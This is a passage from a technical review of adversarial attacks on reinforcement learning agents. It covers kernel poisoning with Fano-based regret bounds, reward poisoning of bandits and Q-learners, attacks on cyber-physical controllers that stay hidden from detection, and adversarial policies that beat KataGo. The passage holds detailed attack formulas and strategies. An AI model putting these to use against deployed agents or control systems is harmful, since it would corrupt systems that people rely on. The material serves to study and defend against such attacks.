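Here $H(X)$ is the agent's uncertainty about the true kernel before training, in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is its average uncertainty afterwards. In the robot example, $H(X)$ is 1 bit. If the attacker swaps the slip rates with probability 0.1, training provides 0.53 bits. At a probability of 0.5, training provides none, and at 1 it provides the full bit, because the robot can reverse a swap that always happens.

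The attacker looks for the rule that reveals least within a budget $B$:

$$\min_{P(Y \mid X)} I(X;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(X,Y)\big] \le B,$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of making the agent train in $y$ when the truth is $x$. Engineers solve the same kind of problem in data compression, where rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that can describe a signal within a permitted level of distortion. Lu and colleagues also consider an attacker who maximises regret directly within the same budget.

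A rule that leaks a little information is risky for the attacker if they draw a new kernel for each round of training. Swapping with probability 0.4 reveals about 0.03 bits per round, but after 101 independent rounds, an agent that believed the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time. Extra rounds don't help the agent if the rule reveals no information.

### From missing information to lost reward

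For each true kernel, Lu and colleagues take the agent's loss of value from the starting state where it loses most. Regret is the average of this loss over the possible true kernels and the attacker's draws. They bound it from below in three steps:

1. Let $g$ be the value gap, the least that the agent can lose in this sense when its policy isn't the best one for the true kernel. Regret is then at least $g$ times the probability that the agent has the wrong policy.
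2. If every kernel has a different best policy, an agent with the right policy has in effect identified the true kernel. The probability of a wrong policy is therefore at least $P_e$, the error rate of the best possible guess at the true kernel.
3. Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on $P_e$.

With $n$ possible kernels, they state the inequality as

$$H(P_e) + P_e \log_2 n \;\ge\; H(X \mid Y).$$

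Suppose the agent has made its guess and somebody now tells it the truth. The news that the guess was right or wrong carries $H(P_e)$ bits on average, where $H(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. If the guess was wrong, naming the true kernel takes at most another $\log_2 n$ bits. Together, these must cover all the uncertainty that was left after training. Since $H(P_e)$ is never more than 1, it follows that

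$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; g \times \frac{H(X) - I(X;Y) - 1}{\log_2 n}.$$

This last simplification makes the lower limit on the error rate much weaker when there are few kernels. The table shows the lower limits when all kernels are equally likely and training provides no information.

| Possible kernels | Simplified bound | Fano's inequality as stated | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
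| 6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

With two kernels, as in most of the paper's examples, the simplified bound does not guarantee that the agent suffers any regret. A sharper version of the inequality replaces $\log_2 n$ with $\log_2(n-1)$, because a wrong guess leaves only $n-1$ candidates. This version gives the true error rate in every row, so the simplified bound is weak because of its formula, not because the attack is weak.

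The value gap can also make the bound weak. In the robot example, $g$ is 0.37 and the true error rate is 0.5, and their product is exactly the 0.18 that the informed robot loses. But $g$ is the smallest possible loss, and a large environment often has a state where two actions are almost equally good. The bound is then close to zero, however much the agent loses in practice.

The second step also works only if each kernel has a different best policy. If the office tiles had a slip rate of either 20% or 30%, the attacker could hide which it was and the robot would lose nothing, because it should take the carpet in both cases.

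### An agent that cannot trust its controls

Lu and colleagues' main worked example has three states in a circle and three commands: left, right and stay. The discount factor is 0.9, and staying in the third state earns 0.95 per step, far more than anything else. In kernel $X_1$, the commands work as named. In $X_2$, "left" moves the agent right, "right" keeps it where it is, and "stay" moves it left. Each kernel is equally likely to be the true one, and the attacker picks the one the agent trains in at random, with equal probability.

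The agent's reported best response is a compromise between the best policies for the two kernels. Its reported regret is 3.84, about 44.3% of the agent's value without an attack.

These figures seem to come from a calculation that stopped too early. Staying in the third state forever is worth $0.95/(1-0.9) = 9.5$, but the paper gives 8.66. Solving the equations exactly gives the compromise policy a regret of 4.29. The best policy for $X_1$ does slightly better, with a regret of 4.20. This regret is 44% of 9.5, so the reported percentage is about right.

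The general bound is much weaker. The value gap here is 0.77, so even taken as stated, the inequality guarantees a regret of only about 0.17.

Uncertainty about the kernel makes it harder to choose a policy. In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every state. Lu and colleagues prove that this may not be true when an agent has to choose one fixed policy for several possible kernels. In their two-state example, the policies that are best from state 0 have an average value of 4.65 from that state and 5.17 from state 1. The policies that are best from state 1 average 5.89 from that state but only 1.41 from state 0. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) explains that the value function in such problems doesn't give the value of being in a state, because the agent doesn't know which model applies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes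 that finding the best policy for a weighted set of models may not be feasible when their transition probabilities differ.

The three-state example doesn't support the paper's additional claim that policy iteration, a standard planning method, can miss a policy that is best from every state. With exact values, the compromise policy averages 4.79 from the second state and the one that policy iteration returns averages 4.85, so neither is best from every state.

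### Does the attack need randomness?

Lu and colleagues say that a victim can defeat a deterministic attack, unlike their random one, by reversing it. This works only if each true kernel leads to a different training kernel. If the attacker always shows $X_2$, whatever the true kernel is, the agent cannot infer the true kernel from what it sees in training.

In the budget experiments on the three-state example, it costs 1.5 to show $X_2$ when $X_1$ is true and 2 to show $X_1$ when $X_2$ is true. Showing the true kernel is free. Since each kernel is true half the time, the average costs are as follows:

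| Attack | Information revealed (bits) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the true kernel | 1 | 0 |
| Always show the other kernel | 1 | 1.75 |
| Choose by an even draw | 0 | 0.875 |
| Always show $X_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Always show $X_2$ | 0 | 0.75 |

Always showing $X_2$ reveals as little as the even draw and requires less of the attacker. The agent fails because different true kernels produce the same training experience, and randomness is only one way to arrange this. The attacker doesn't need to know which kernel is true.

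The budget curves fit this explanation. The highest regret the attacker can cause rises with the budget until it reaches its maximum of about 44.3% at a budget of 0.711. An attacker who minimises mutual information instead reaches the maximum at 0.7285. Both budgets are slightly below 0.75 because a small leak of information need not change what the agent does. With exact values, an agent that picks one fixed action per state keeps the best policy for $X_1$ as long as it thinks $X_1$ is at least 48% likely. The attacker can therefore always show $X_2$ when it is the true kernel, and show $X_2$ about 94% of the time when the true kernel is $X_1$. This attack needs a budget of 0.70 and causes as much regret as a perfect attack. The agent trains in $X_2$ in 97% of cases, so the fully effective attack with the smallest budget is almost deterministic.

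Randomness helps the attacker more when no single training kernel is within reach from every true one. Suppose the office floor has a slip rate of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, all equally likely, and the attacker can shift the practice floor's rate by at most five percentage points. No fixed mapping can make all four look the same. The best one shows 10% for the three lowest rates and reveals 0.81 bits about the true rate. A random rule reveals only 0.5 bits if it shows 10% when the true rate is 5%, 15% when it is 20%, and either with equal probability when it is 10% or 15%.

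### Tests on learning agents

The paper also tests the attack on agents that learn by trial and error, including one that uses Q-learning in a grid of 12 states. That agent receives a reward of 1 in one final cell and −1 in another, with a penalty of 0.04 per move. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 in one kernel and 0.2 in the other, and otherwise moves sideways. Each kernel is equally likely to be the true one, and the attacker picks the training kernel at random with equal probability. Lu and colleagues report that the agent's regret is higher under this attack than under a deterministic attack that the agent can reverse.

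However, they calculate this regret for a victim that uses the policy it learned in the false environment, whereas the theorem covers an agent that knows the attacker's rule and allows for it. In the robot example, trusting the training made regret five times as large (0.91 instead of 0.18), so an experiment on a trusting victim may greatly overstate an informed victim's regret.

In another experiment, the attacker adds a constant offset to a DQN agent's observations throughout training on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. With equal probability, the offset is either zero or 0.3 in size on each of the four readings (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed). An offset of 0.3 is very large for this task, since every reading normally starts within 0.05 of zero. An agent that had learned a policy for each offset could therefore tell which one to use from its first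 observation after training.

In the last experiment, the attacker relabels three states at random in every training episode. There are six possible relabellings and six equally likely true kernels, and the agent estimates the kernel from 100 transitions per episode. Regret rose over the 20 episodes tested. But the agent's rewards lie between 1.0 and 1.3 in one state, 2.0 and 2.3 in another, and 3.0 and 3.3 in the third. If the attacker changes only the state labels, an agent could use its rewards to work out the true state at every step. To hide the state completely, an attacker would have to disguise everything the agent receives, including the rewards.

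### What happens after training?

Lu and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs about the kernel stay ambiguous throughout training, and they evaluate the agent on a fixed policy. They do not consider an agent that keeps learning from genuine experience after the attack ends.

In the three-state example, such an agent would recover almost at once, because every command leads to a different state in each kernel and one genuine move is enough to tell them apart. The agent can start with the best policy for $X_1$ and switch if the first move has the wrong result, which cuts its regret from 4.20 to 0.74. In the 12-state grid, five moves made away from the walls would identify the kernel correctly 94% of the time.

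Several older results suggest that this kind of recovery is common. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) treats an agent that is still uncertain after training as facing a partially observable MDP, in which the hidden part is the environment it is in. The best policy can use what the agent observes after training to work out which environment that is. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) studies agents that train in many randomly varied simulators. If the real environment is one of a finite set of simulated ones, the average loss per step of an agent with memory can tend to zero as its real-world task gets longer.

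Gopalan and Mannor (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, analyse an agent that never stops learning. It keeps a probability for each possible kernel, draws one according to these probabilities, and follows the best policy for that kernel until it returns to its starting state. It then updates the probabilities and draws again. With high probability, the number of wrong actions grows only with the logarithm of time, provided the agent initially gives enough probability to kernels close to the true one. An attack that reveals nothing leaves an informed agent with the beliefs it had before training, so it doesn't stop the agent from meeting this condition. A trusting agent may have ruled out the true kernel altogether, and this method can't then recover it.

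The guarantee also assumes that the agent can always return to its starting state. A robot that falls down the stairs while learning how its controls work may be unable to do so.

Even when mistakes are reversible, an agent can lose more by learning than it gains. If the parcel robot's slip rate on the tiles is really 20%, it needs about 12 trips over them before the evidence favours 20% over 5% by a factor of 20, at a total loss of about 39. If the rate is really 5%, learning this gains only 0.37 per delivery. Testing the tiles is therefore worthwhile on average only if the robot has roughly a hundred deliveries ahead of it. With fewer, even an agent that can learn the rate may do best to remain uncertain.

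Agents can recover faster by sharing what they know. In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023), agents in similar environments train a shared model of how such environments respond to actions. After deployment, an agent whose training was poisoned fits this model to a few genuine transitions, then repairs its policy using runs simulated with the model. In a 3D grid world, agents performed well again after two episodes of interaction. The method assumes that nobody has corrupted the sharing network, and it requires the clean experience that Lu and colleagues leave out.

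No one appears to have published a direct reply to Lu and colleagues in 2026. The closest new result comes from Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, who study $N$ agents learning about one environment through a central server. A fraction $f$ of them, less than half, know everything and may send the server any false information they like. With $T$ observations per agent, Maity and Mitra's method learns the Q-values with an error of roughly

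$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}} + \frac{f}{\sqrt{T}},$$

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and how often the agents visit each state and action. The second term is the harm the attackers do. Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid a loss of this order, and adding more agents does not reduce it. If 10% of the agents are corrupt, the two terms are equal at 100 agents, and beyond that a larger group helps little. But both terms shrink as each honest agent collects more data. An attacker who controls only a minority of the agents can therefore slow learning but can't stop it, whereas Lu and colleagues' attacker controls everything the agent sees in training.

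## What does it cost an attacker not to know the environment?

The corrupt agents in Maity and Mitra's study knew everything about their environment, and most of the other attacks described so far need at least some of that knowledge. An attacker may not know the environment's dynamics, the agent's policy or learning rule, or the agent's true rewards. The table shows which of these the attacker must know for each attack.

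| Attack | Dynamics | Policy or learning rule | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering each image by FGSM | Not needed | Needed, or a substitute | Not needed |
| Planning observation attacks in advance to minimise return | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Perfect illusory attack | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Fixed reward poisoning towards a chosen policy | Needed | Not needed if the agent learns efficiently | Needed |
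| Adaptive reward poisoning of a Q-learner | Needed | Needed, with its current estimates | Needed |
| Backdoor planted through a malicious simulator | Attacker controls them | Not needed | Not needed |

An attacker might know the dynamics of an environment small enough to fit in a table, but *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) points out that this knowledge is hard to get in large environments. Attacks labelled "black-box" often still assume it. In Xu's *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, the "black-box" attacker doesn't know how the agent learns but has full knowledge of its training environment. An attacker who lacks both kinds of knowledge is called "double-black-box".

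### The bandit

The simplest case is the bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ options with unknown average rewards. The agent's choices don't change any state, so the environment consists only of these averages and the noise around them.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) study an attacker who wants the agent to keep choosing a target option that isn't the best. The attacker sees each choice and its true reward, then decides how much to subtract from the reward before the agent receives it. One of the agents they attack is $\epsilon$-greedy, which usually picks the option with the highest measured average reward, but in round $t$ picks at random with a probability proportional to $1/t$.

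An attacker who knows the averages waits until the agent tries a better option $i$, then lowers the reward by slightly more than $\Delta_i$, the gap between that option's average and the target's. The target now looks best, so the agent tries the others only when it explores. The number of such tries grows like $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/T$, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. Ten times as many rounds therefore add only a fixed number of tries. The attacker's total cost, the sum of everything it subtracts, is of order

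$$\sum_i \Delta_i \log T.$$

Raising the target's rewards instead would be far more expensive, because the attacker would have to pay in almost every round.

An attacker who doesn't know the gaps could subtract the same amount every time, but this fails if the amount is smaller than the largest gap and wastes effort if it is much larger. Jun and colleagues' attacker estimates the averages from the rewards it sees. Each time the agent tries another option, the attacker subtracts just enough to bring that option's measured average below the target's by a safety margin of $2\beta(N)$, where

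$$\beta(N) = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\left(2\log N + \log\frac{\pi^2 K}{3\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the agent has chosen the target, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that some estimate is off by more than $\beta$. The margin is twice $\beta$ because the target's measured average may start too high by $\beta$ and later settle too low by $\beta$. For an $\epsilon$-greedy agent, the cost is then of order

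$$\sum_i \Delta_i \log T + \sigma K \sqrt{\log T},$$

leaving out factors that grow even more slowly. The second term is the price of ignorance. It becomes less important over time, but slowly. Going from 100 rounds to 100 million only halves its size relative to the first.

### How noise widens the margin

The margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. In the earlier example, the two options have average rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, a gap of 0.4, and the standard deviation is 0.5. With $\delta = 0.025$, the margin is 3.3 after one reward from the target, 0.54 after 100 rewards and 0.07 after 10,000.

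The next table shows roughly how much the attacker has subtracted in total when the agent explores with probability $2/t$. The calculation uses the average number of tries and ignores chance errors in the measured averages.

| Rounds | Attacker knows the averages | Must estimate, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Must estimate, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Must estimate, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
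| 100 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 8.8 |

The uninformed attacker subtracts more from the rewards than the informed one, and almost all of the extra comes at the start. As the margin shrinks, these early subtractions prove larger than necessary, so the attacker can leave later rewards unchanged for a long time. With moderate noise, the informed attacker has subtracted nearly as much in total by round 100,000.

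The large early subtractions could reveal the attack. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker has to lower the first reward from the better option by about 3.7, from 1.0 to −2.7, which is more than seven standard deviations below normal. Jun and colleagues put no limit on the size of a subtraction, and their attacker doesn't try to avoid detection.

In one simulation, the gap and the noise were both 0.1. Under attack, the agent chose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack.

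They also attacked UCB, a learning rule that adds a bonus to the average of each option the agent has rarely tried. If the attacker knows in advance that the agent will run for $T$ rounds, its cost against UCB grows only with $\sqrt{\log T}$, even without knowing the averages. This is less than the cost to an informed attacker who subtracts little more than the gap, because a larger subtraction makes the agent avoid an option for longer. An informed attacker could also make larger subtractions, and its cost would then grow at the same rate. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) also achieves a cost of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proves a lower limit on the cost of any attack, which shows that little improvement is possible.

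An attacker who replaces the agent's choices doesn't need to know the average rewards either. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) shows that such an attacker can make a UCB agent choose the target very often, at an attack cost that grows with $\log T$.

### The attacker's own exploration problem

In the bandit setting, the attacker collects data without extra effort because the agent tries every option anyway. But an agent with a fixed policy may never take the actions the attacker wants to know about.

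Suppose the parcel robot always takes the carpet, and an attacker can send it over the tiles by swapping a command. The attacker knows that the slip rate is either 5% or 20%, and that both are equally likely. If it is 20%, each swap lowers the robot's reward by 3.25. If it is 5%, the tiles are the better route and each swap raises the reward by 0.37. Suppose also that the attacker counts the effort and risk of each swap as a loss of 2.

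An attacker that knows the slip rate swaps only when it is 20%, for a net gain of 1.25 per delivery. Over 100 deliveries, its net gain averages 62.5 across the two cases. An attacker that doesn't know the slip rate would lose an average of 0.56 per swap, so without further information it should not swap.

The attacker could instead probe by swapping the command on the first ten deliveries, and continue only if the robot crashes at least three times. It loses a net 5.6 on average during the probes. It then continues in 76% of cases if the slip rate is 20% and in 7% of cases if the rate is 5%, for an overall gain of about 30. This is about half of what it could have gained if it had known the slip rate. With fewer than about 25 deliveries, the attacker would lose more from the ten probes than it gained from them.

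Probing can also reveal the attack, since even one probe puts the robot on a tile when it had chosen the carpet. The attacker could watch the robot without this risk, but would learn nothing about the tiles because the robot never crosses them on its own.

### Making the victims explore

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker that makes its victims explore the environment for it. The attacker starts with no knowledge of the dynamics, the rewards or the agents' learning rules. $L$ agents learn in the same environment one after another, for $T$ steps each. The attacker sees their states, actions and true rewards, and can change the rewards. Its cost is the average change per step, plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every step on which an agent departs from the attacker's chosen policy.

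The attack, called U2, has two phases:

1. For the first few agents, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin flip that pays 0 or 1. It records what the environment really does in response to their actions.
2. Once it has enough data, it lists all the environments that fit the data. It then lowers the rewards for unwanted actions by enough to make the chosen policy best in every one of them, and applies these reductions to the remaining agents.

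The coin flips work because they give every action the same average reward, and the agent can't rule out that one action is slightly better without trying them all many times. An agent guaranteed to learn a near-optimal policy in any environment must therefore try every action in every state. A more accurate guarantee gives the attacker more data. Halving the error it permits quadruples the minimum number of visits to each state and action that Rakhsha and colleagues can prove.

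In the second phase, the attacker lowers the reward for an unwanted action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\hat{\Delta}(s,a) = \max\left(0,\; Q_{\text{high}}(s,a) - V_{\text{low}}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}(s)}\right).$$

$Q_{\text{high}}$ is the highest value the action could have if the agent follows the chosen policy afterwards, and $V_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest value the chosen policy could have from that state. The margin $\varepsilon$ is how much better the chosen policy must be than any other, and $\mu_{\text{low}}$ is the smallest discounted share of time that an agent that takes $a$ in $s$ might spend in $s$. An informed attacker uses the same formula with the true values. As in the bandit, the uninformed attacker makes larger changes to allow for its errors.

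With high probability, the attack costs at most

$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,C + \big(\Delta_{\max} + \lambda + m\big)\frac{n_T}{T}$$

per step. The first term is for exploration: $k_0$ bounds the number of agents the attacker uses up, and $C$ bounds the cost of each exploring step. In the second term, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the informed attacker's largest reduction, $n_T$ limits how often an efficient learner strays from the best policy, and $m$ is the extra reduction the uninformed attacker allows itself. The informed attacker's bound is the second term without $m$. Since $k_0$ grows only with the logarithm of $L$, the exploration term becomes negligible if there are enough victims.

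Exploration can require a very large number of visits. Suppose an environment has ten states, two actions, rewards spread over a range of 1, and noise of the same size. The attacker accepts $m = 1$ and wants to be 95% sure that the true environment stays on its list. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 agents, the rule for ending exploration requires at least 19 million visits to every action in every state. If each agent trains for a million steps, exploration uses up at least 386 agents. With 100,000 agents, it uses up at least 493, or about 0.5%. At $\gamma = 0.5$, about 18,000 visits to every action in every state could be enough, and a single agent could provide them.

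These requirements come from cautious statistical bounds, so a real attacker might succeed with much less data. The support for U2 is mainly theoretical, so it's hard to tell how much less. The theory also assumes that every policy visits every state at least occasionally. The parcel robot breaks this assumption, because a robot that takes the tiles never visits the carpet.

The exploration phase would also be conspicuous. The robot would receive a reward of 0 or 1 for a crash that normally scores −5, and its training would produce no useful policy. Rakhsha and colleagues judge an attack by the size of its changes and the agents' departures from the chosen policy, but not by the risk that somebody investigates why hundreds of agents have failed to learn. They also analyse a less conspicuous option, in which the attacker watches other agents learn normally before it starts. The attack's guarantee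 then depends on how often those agents have tried their least-tried combination of state and action.

### Learning to alter an unknown environment

*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) studies an attacker who can change physical settings such as ground height or wind strength. The attacker sees the agent's states and actions but not its rewards, and doesn't know how the settings affect the dynamics.

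The attacker trains a neural network to compress a recording of the agent's behaviour into a short list of numbers. Two other networks use these numbers to predict the agent's next action and the environment's next state, so the list must capture both the policy and the dynamics. The attacker also compresses a recording of the behaviour it wants. It then learns, by trial and error, which changes to the settings bring the two lists closer together, with a penalty for large changes.

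The first test of the attack used a small simulated landscape where moving between cells is easier or harder depending on their heights. The attacker wanted the agent to walk around the edge instead of taking the best path. The attack succeeded about as often as the same group's earlier attack, which relied on knowledge of the environment, but training took 19% longer (83,066 seconds instead of 69,537).

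The attack was harder to learn when the attacker was penalized more for changing the heights. Raising the penalty reduced the share of heights it altered from about 45% to 40%, but training took 800 episodes to settle, compared with under 300 at the lower penalty.

In LunarLander, the agent must land a simulated spacecraft. The attacker taught it to hover beside the landing pad by adjusting the wind once every 80 episodes. DQN agents learned to hover within two adjustments and PPO agents within three. An attack trained on one kind of agent also worked on others, although agents with a slower learning method needed ten adjustments.

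The LunarLander results are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent's behaviour was at least 90% similar to the target behaviour, as measured by the attacker's own network. They also had no informed attack to compare theirs with, because the earlier one works only in environments with a limited set of states.

The 19% increase in training time also understates the disadvantage of not knowing the environment. The attacker practises on a stand-in agent, resetting the environment after each attempt, and each attempt covers a stretch of that agent's learning. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the environment or repeated access to the real one, and would have neither with only one chance at one victim.

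### Learning a machine's dynamics by watching

An attacker can learn enough about some machines to attack them just by watching. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti, 2020) analyses an attacker that doesn't know how strongly a linear system's present state affects its next one. The attacker estimates this by watching the states and commands for $L$ steps, then takes over the machine and sends the controller simulated readings based on the estimate.

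The attacker takes no risk while it watches, but its estimation errors can expose it later. Each false reading gives the controller evidence in proportion to the square of the estimation error, and this square typically shrinks in proportion to $1/L$, where $L$ is the watching time. Watching for twice as long therefore halves the evidence per step and doubles the time before the controller notices. Rangi and colleagues prove that the necessary watching time grows in proportion to the time the attacker wants to stay hidden.

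Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a formula for a one-dimensional system whose controller checks whether the variance of the noise looks normal. In the long run, the attacker escapes detection with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{2}{(1+\delta\beta)^{L/2}},$$

where $\delta$ is now the controller's tolerance for errors in the variance and $1/\beta$ is the average squared size of the false readings. In their first example, $\delta\beta$ is about 0.1. The guaranteed probability is then 22% after 20 steps of watching, 81% after 50 and 98% after 100. In simulations of this system, an attacker who had learned for eight steps escaped detection more often than one who replayed a recording of 20.

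More noise lowers this guarantee if the tolerance stays the same. With four times the noise variance, the figure for 100 steps drops from 98% to 41%, because a fixed tolerance is stricter relative to the larger variance. It would also cause more false alarms. If the controller widened the tolerance in proportion to the noise variance, the guarantee would stay the same. Khojasteh and colleagues attribute the drop to less precise estimates, but the noise also makes the machine move more, which gives the attacker more to learn from, and in this example the two effects cancel out.

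### Has the gap narrowed?

The more recent attacks described earlier suggest that attackers need some kinds of knowledge less than others. The 2026 simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues worked without access to the agents' rewards, but the attacker controlled the dynamics.

Not knowing the agent's policy weakens some attacks more than others. In He and colleagues' 2026 tests on Breakout, using a substitute policy weakened FGSM considerably and the strategically timed attack much less.

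Neither study measures how much not knowing the dynamics weakens an attack. Of the attacks discussed here, only the 2022 attack by Xu and colleagues has been compared with an informed attack on the same task, and both attacks needed an environment to practise in. This is too little evidence to say whether the gap between informed and uninformed attacks has narrowed.

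## Can an attacker succeed only by acting in the agent's surroundings?

Most of the attackers described so far altered an observation, a command or a reward, or controlled the agent's training environment. Someone without that access can still affect what an agent observes. A pedestrian can choose where to stand near a self-driving car, and a trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data. An *adversarial policy* is a strategy that one participant follows to make another perform badly.

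Suppose people sometimes cross the parcel robot's carpet. During training, anyone who stood beside the carpet crossed it and was gone one step later, so the robot learned to wait for them. Each wait reduced its return by only 0.73. An attacker who stands beside the carpet and never moves can keep the robot waiting forever and reduce its return to zero, even though the camera image is accurate and the carpet is clear. A robot that couldn't see the attacker would drive past and deliver the parcel.

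The robot's transition kernel depends on how other people behave. If $b$ is another participant's action, $\sigma(b \mid s)$ is that participant's policy and $T$ gives the next state for each pair of actions, then the robot experiences

$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

A participant who changes $\sigma$ changes the kernel without touching the floor or the robot. The robot could in principle learn to respond to any $\sigma$, but it trains only on the behaviour it happens to encounter.

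### Opponents that win by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of attack in contests between two simulated robots. The researchers chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because exploiting an agent in a cooperative task doesn't prove that it has made a mistake. For example, pedestrians can easily delay a car that always brakes for them, but the car is still right to brake.

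The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues then fixed the victim's policy, so the attacker again had an MDP to solve. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its network. It learned by trial and error for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and its only reward came at the end of each contest and depended on whether it won or lost.

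In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner usually fell over too, without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's readings of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner doesn't see the blocker |
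|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner did better against a normal blocker when it could see, but far better against the adversarial blocker when it was blind. The adversarial blocker must therefore have won through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

In most cases, the attacker has to search unfamiliar situations for ones that the victim handles badly. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp were also unlike anything in the victims' training, yet they won less than 1% of the time in this game and in sumo wrestling. They did better in a penalty shootout, where they won 30% to 50% of contests.

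The attack also worked less well when the attacker had fewer options. In sumo, a robot loses if it falls, so the attacker couldn't lie down and knelt in the middle of the ring instead. It won 88% of contests against one victim but only 62% and 45% against two others, which was worse than normal opponents did. It did worse still when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim then receives only 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints, compared with 24 for two-legged robots. But four-legged robots are presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

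Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first. The new blocker lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the extra training may have fixed the runner's original confusion but left a more ordinary weakness.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

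These simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so more skilled agents might not have had the same weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, try to enclose territory, and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely.

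KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search through possible continuations improves on these judgements. Researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with a random network and played first against an early, weaker version of KataGo, then against later versions, and then against versions that searched more. Training required being able to run KataGo on any position, which anyone can do because the program is public, but it didn't require access to the numbers inside KataGo's network.

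The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

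They repeated the training against this improved version and obtained a different attack, the *cyclic attack*. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, which even an amateur would see. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so a rule that made it search longer when its estimate was uncertain would probably not have helped.

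The cyclic attacker won all 1,048 games against the improved KataGo without search, and 97% of games against the original version at 4,096 visits, where it plays well above human level. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games. The attacker used only 600 visits. It played Go poorly and lost to amateurs, who would have had no chance against KataGo.

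Go has no dice and no hidden pieces, so the attack can't rely on randomness in the environment or on false information about the board. KataGo has the exact rules, but it must estimate which positions are winning because there are far too many to work out. More search improves these estimates, which is why the attacker's win rate falls as the number of visits rises, but the improvement is slow.

Randomness in KataGo's play makes this attacker's task harder. If KataGo always played the same move in the same position, an attacker who had won once could repeat the game move for move. Because KataGo's play varies, the attacker needs a strategy that works across many games. The cyclic attack is general enough for people to use. A Go expert on the research team learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and also won after giving the program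 a nine-stone head start. The trained attacker did less well against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Three attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits. After further training, however, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again with a cyclic attack.

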